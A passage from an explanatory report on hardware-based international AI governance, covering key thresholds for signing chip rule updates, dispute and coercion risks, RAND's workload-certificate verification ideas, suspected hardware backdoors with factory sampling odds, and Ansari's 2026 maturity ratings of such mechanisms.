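If all five parties must sign and E loses its update key, nobody can change the rules on existing devices again, even to replace E's key. The other four could be allowed to replace it, but then they could falsely claim that E's key was lost and install a key they control. E therefore needs backups of its update key, even though it is often better not to back up ordinary signing keys.

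### Keeping the chips running during a dispute

If updates expire and one state refuses to sign the next, every device could lock. That state could demand almost anything in return for its signature. If it had already freed its own chips from the rules, it could disable everyone else's by withholding its signature.

Aarne and Petrie's answer is to set a lower threshold for extending the current rules than for changing them. With five states, the choice looks like this:

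| Signatures needed to extend | States that can shut everything down by refusing | States that can secretly keep old rules alive |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 1 |
| 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 5 | 1 | 5 |

The last column matters after all five have agreed on stricter rules. A state could then quietly sign an extension of the old rules and use it in some of its own data centres, where the devices could not detect that newer rules exist. If three signatures are required, three states would have to conspire in either direction, which seems a sensible compromise.

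Devices could also report which version they are running, but a state could claim that some of its chips were lost in transit and move them to a secret site. Each state could also keep its update key inside a guarantee processor that numbers everything it signs, so that a secret extension would leave a gap or a duplicate. This works only if no other copy of the key exists. Petrie and Aarne note that it is easy to prove a state signed something, but proving that it did not would probably take evidence from every device that holds its key. The other four states would presumably want to witness the ceremony where that key was generated.

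Default rules offer another way out of deadlock. Under them, a device whose rules have expired could still run any program in a small cluster with a slow outside connection, as well as models that the states had approved earlier. Hospitals and businesses could keep working while governments argued. But if someone found a flaw in the default rules, the states couldn't fix it without the users' cooperation. Generous defaults would also weaken the agreement, while strict ones would make an expiry nearly as damaging as a shutdown. Aarne and Petrie doubt that major states would accept being confined to default rules indefinitely, because the rules would keep them out of frontier research.

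### Coercion and sovereignty

A majority could use the rules against one state, for example by slowing down a type of chip that only this state uses, or by threatening to do so until it shares its technology. States could try to forbid such rules in advance, but it is hard to define an unfair rule precisely enough for a chip to detect it. A simpler safeguard is a ratchet, which lets rules only become more permissive, but it would also stop the states from tightening the rules when they discovered a new danger.

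For licences, Aarne and Petrie suggest that a signature from any one of five major states could be enough. A device would then stop working only if all five refused to sign, so a state could keep its chips running with its own key or an ally's. The same arrangement lets a state license chips it uses to break the rules. If the chips have supposedly gone missing, the other four states can withhold their signatures, but they can't easily tell whether the fifth has withheld its own.

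Ansari considers the objection to remote shutdown political rather than technical. A few chip-producing states, above all the United States, would gain power over infrastructure that other countries depend on. The International Atomic Energy Agency, the usual model for an AI inspectorate, can't shut down any country's reactors. Smaller states might share a single vote, but this would give each of them little protection.

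States can avoid much of this by agreeing only to verify compliance. Their chips would sign claims about what they had done, but nobody else could stop the chips, and a state that broke the rules would face retaliation by ordinary means. Aarne and Petrie think such agreements would probably be more stable, because other states could respond to a violation at once instead of first having to free their own chips from the rules.

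### What verification asks of a chip

*Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a RAND working paper (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), examines what a state would need to check a rival's claims. Built-in verification depends first on secure boot, which lets a chip run only approved system software. Disabling secure boot must at least leave evidence that an inspector can find. The chip must also hold a private signing key that its owner can't read or replace unnoticed.

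Normally the manufacturer approves the system software. Baker and colleagues suggest that if one side distrusts the manufacturer, it might be possible to revoke the manufacturer's key and transfer that authority to the verifier. The chip's owner would then be running software that a rival had approved, so both sides would probably want to sign each version.

The approved software would produce workload certificates, which are signed records of the code and data behind a model or its output. Earlier examples of signed claims dealt mainly with whether a record was authentic. Between states, the set of records also has to be complete, because a state could train a forbidden model and simply delete the certificate. Baker and colleagues describe several ways to detect this:

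- The chip keeps a count of its certificates in storage that the owner can't reset.
- The chip slows down unless the verifier confirms that it has received the latest certificates.
- Each certificate states how much computing it covers, and the verifier compares the sum with what the chips could have done.

If the owner of a declared data centre says its 1,000 accelerators ran almost continuously for 30 days, the certificates should add up to about 720,000 accelerator-hours. If they add up to 600,000, the owner has to explain the other 120,000. This comparison depends on knowing how many chips there are, and it can't detect undeclared data centres.

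A state might also mix in a few altered chips that keep no records. The unaltered chips could guard against this by requiring proof that every other chip in the cluster runs the approved software.

In confidential tests, as in double-blind evaluations, a rival could design its secret questions to extract the model. Limiting the answer to "pass" or "fail" would reveal very little of it. Baker and colleagues also describe a licensing scheme in which a small, known group of the owner's own chips would approve all licence requests. The verifier would monitor the traffic to those chips, so it would learn about every licensed chip but couldn't refuse a licence.

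They doubt that current AI chips are secure enough for any of this. They think fixing insecure designs could require replacing chips on the scale of 4 million, which would cost $120 billion at $30,000 each. They therefore recommend combining built-in features with separate monitoring devices that both sides have examined, and with whistleblowers, interviews and intelligence work.

### Suspected back doors

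All these schemes fail if the country that designed the chip built a backdoor into it. Such suspicions have a precedent, as many people believe that the US National Security Agency deliberately weakened Dual_EC_DRBG, a standard method for generating random numbers. Aarne and Petrie discuss three ways for rivals to arrive at hardware they can all accept.

They could design it together and justify every choice to each other. Anyone hiding a back door would then have to defend the design to engineers whose job is to find it. This is probably the best approach for the enclosure, because physical protection is harder to verify mathematically than software or a chip's logic. It also takes the most time and cooperation.

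Two blocs that can't work together could each build a guarantee processor to the same specification. Every device would contain both processors and lock if their outputs differed, so a back door in one processor couldn't approve anything on its own. But either bloc could hide a command that makes its processor produce a different output, which would let it shut down the other side's devices. Aarne and Petrie leave open the details of how the processors would be connected.

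Finally, each bloc could build the enclosures for the other's chips, which would give each a reason to make them strong. Aarne and Petrie reject this approach for guarantee processors, because a bloc could build in flaws that restrict its rival's chips.

Someone also has to check that the factory built what the designers agreed on. Aarne and Petrie propose cameras, inspectors from each bloc on site, and detailed examination of about one finished device in 1,000, chosen at random. If a factory slips in m altered devices, the chance that the sample contains at least one is 1 − 0.999^m:

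| Altered devices | Chance of sampling at least one | What so few devices could do |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 63% | Help train a forbidden model |
| 10 | 1% | Run or adapt a model against the rules |
| 1 | 0.1% | Possibly leak a model's weights |

Raising the inspection rate to three in 1,000 devices would catch a batch of 1,000 altered devices about 95% of the time, but no affordable rate would reliably find a single one. Random inspection therefore works much better for enforcing rules about large training runs than for protecting weights that one state has lent to another. Shipping devices to randomly chosen customers helps a little, because whoever altered a device can't be sure of receiving it.

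### How far along the proposals are

In April 2026, Ansari rated 20 hardware-based ways of governing AI on a four-point scale, from "currently deployable" to "speculative". Ansari based the ratings on published work, so they could leave out classified or commercial projects.

| Mechanism | Ansari's rating |
|---|---|
| Physical inspection of data centres and factories | Currently deployable |
| Remote attestation based on commercial TEEs | Near-term |
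| Remote attestation that withstands hostile states | Requires research and development |
| FlexHEG claims about training | Requires research and development |
| Remote shutdown of chips | Requires research and development; politically speculative |
| Joint cryptographic control of training runs | Speculative |

Under joint control, a large training run could start only after every required party, or a majority in some versions, had signed an approval. Ansari found no prototype and listed unanswered questions about how to manage the keys, what to do when a signatory doesn't respond, who chooses the signatories, and how much delay the approvals would add.

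Graphcore's experimental chip started a training job only after every participant had released its keys, so the basic cryptography is feasible. If a hospital refuses to release its keys, it withholds only its own scans, and the others can train without them. Joint control between governments is harder to enforce because one government's refusal stops another country's computers, and that country owns the building they are in and has every reason to try to bypass the controls.

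Ansari cites an estimate that such features would take 18 months to four years to develop, and that it would take another four years for enough chips to have them. AI tools may shorten the design work but do less to speed up the replacement of chips already in use. If development began in 2027, an agreement could hardly rely on these chips before about 2032, and states would have to depend mostly on inspectors until then.
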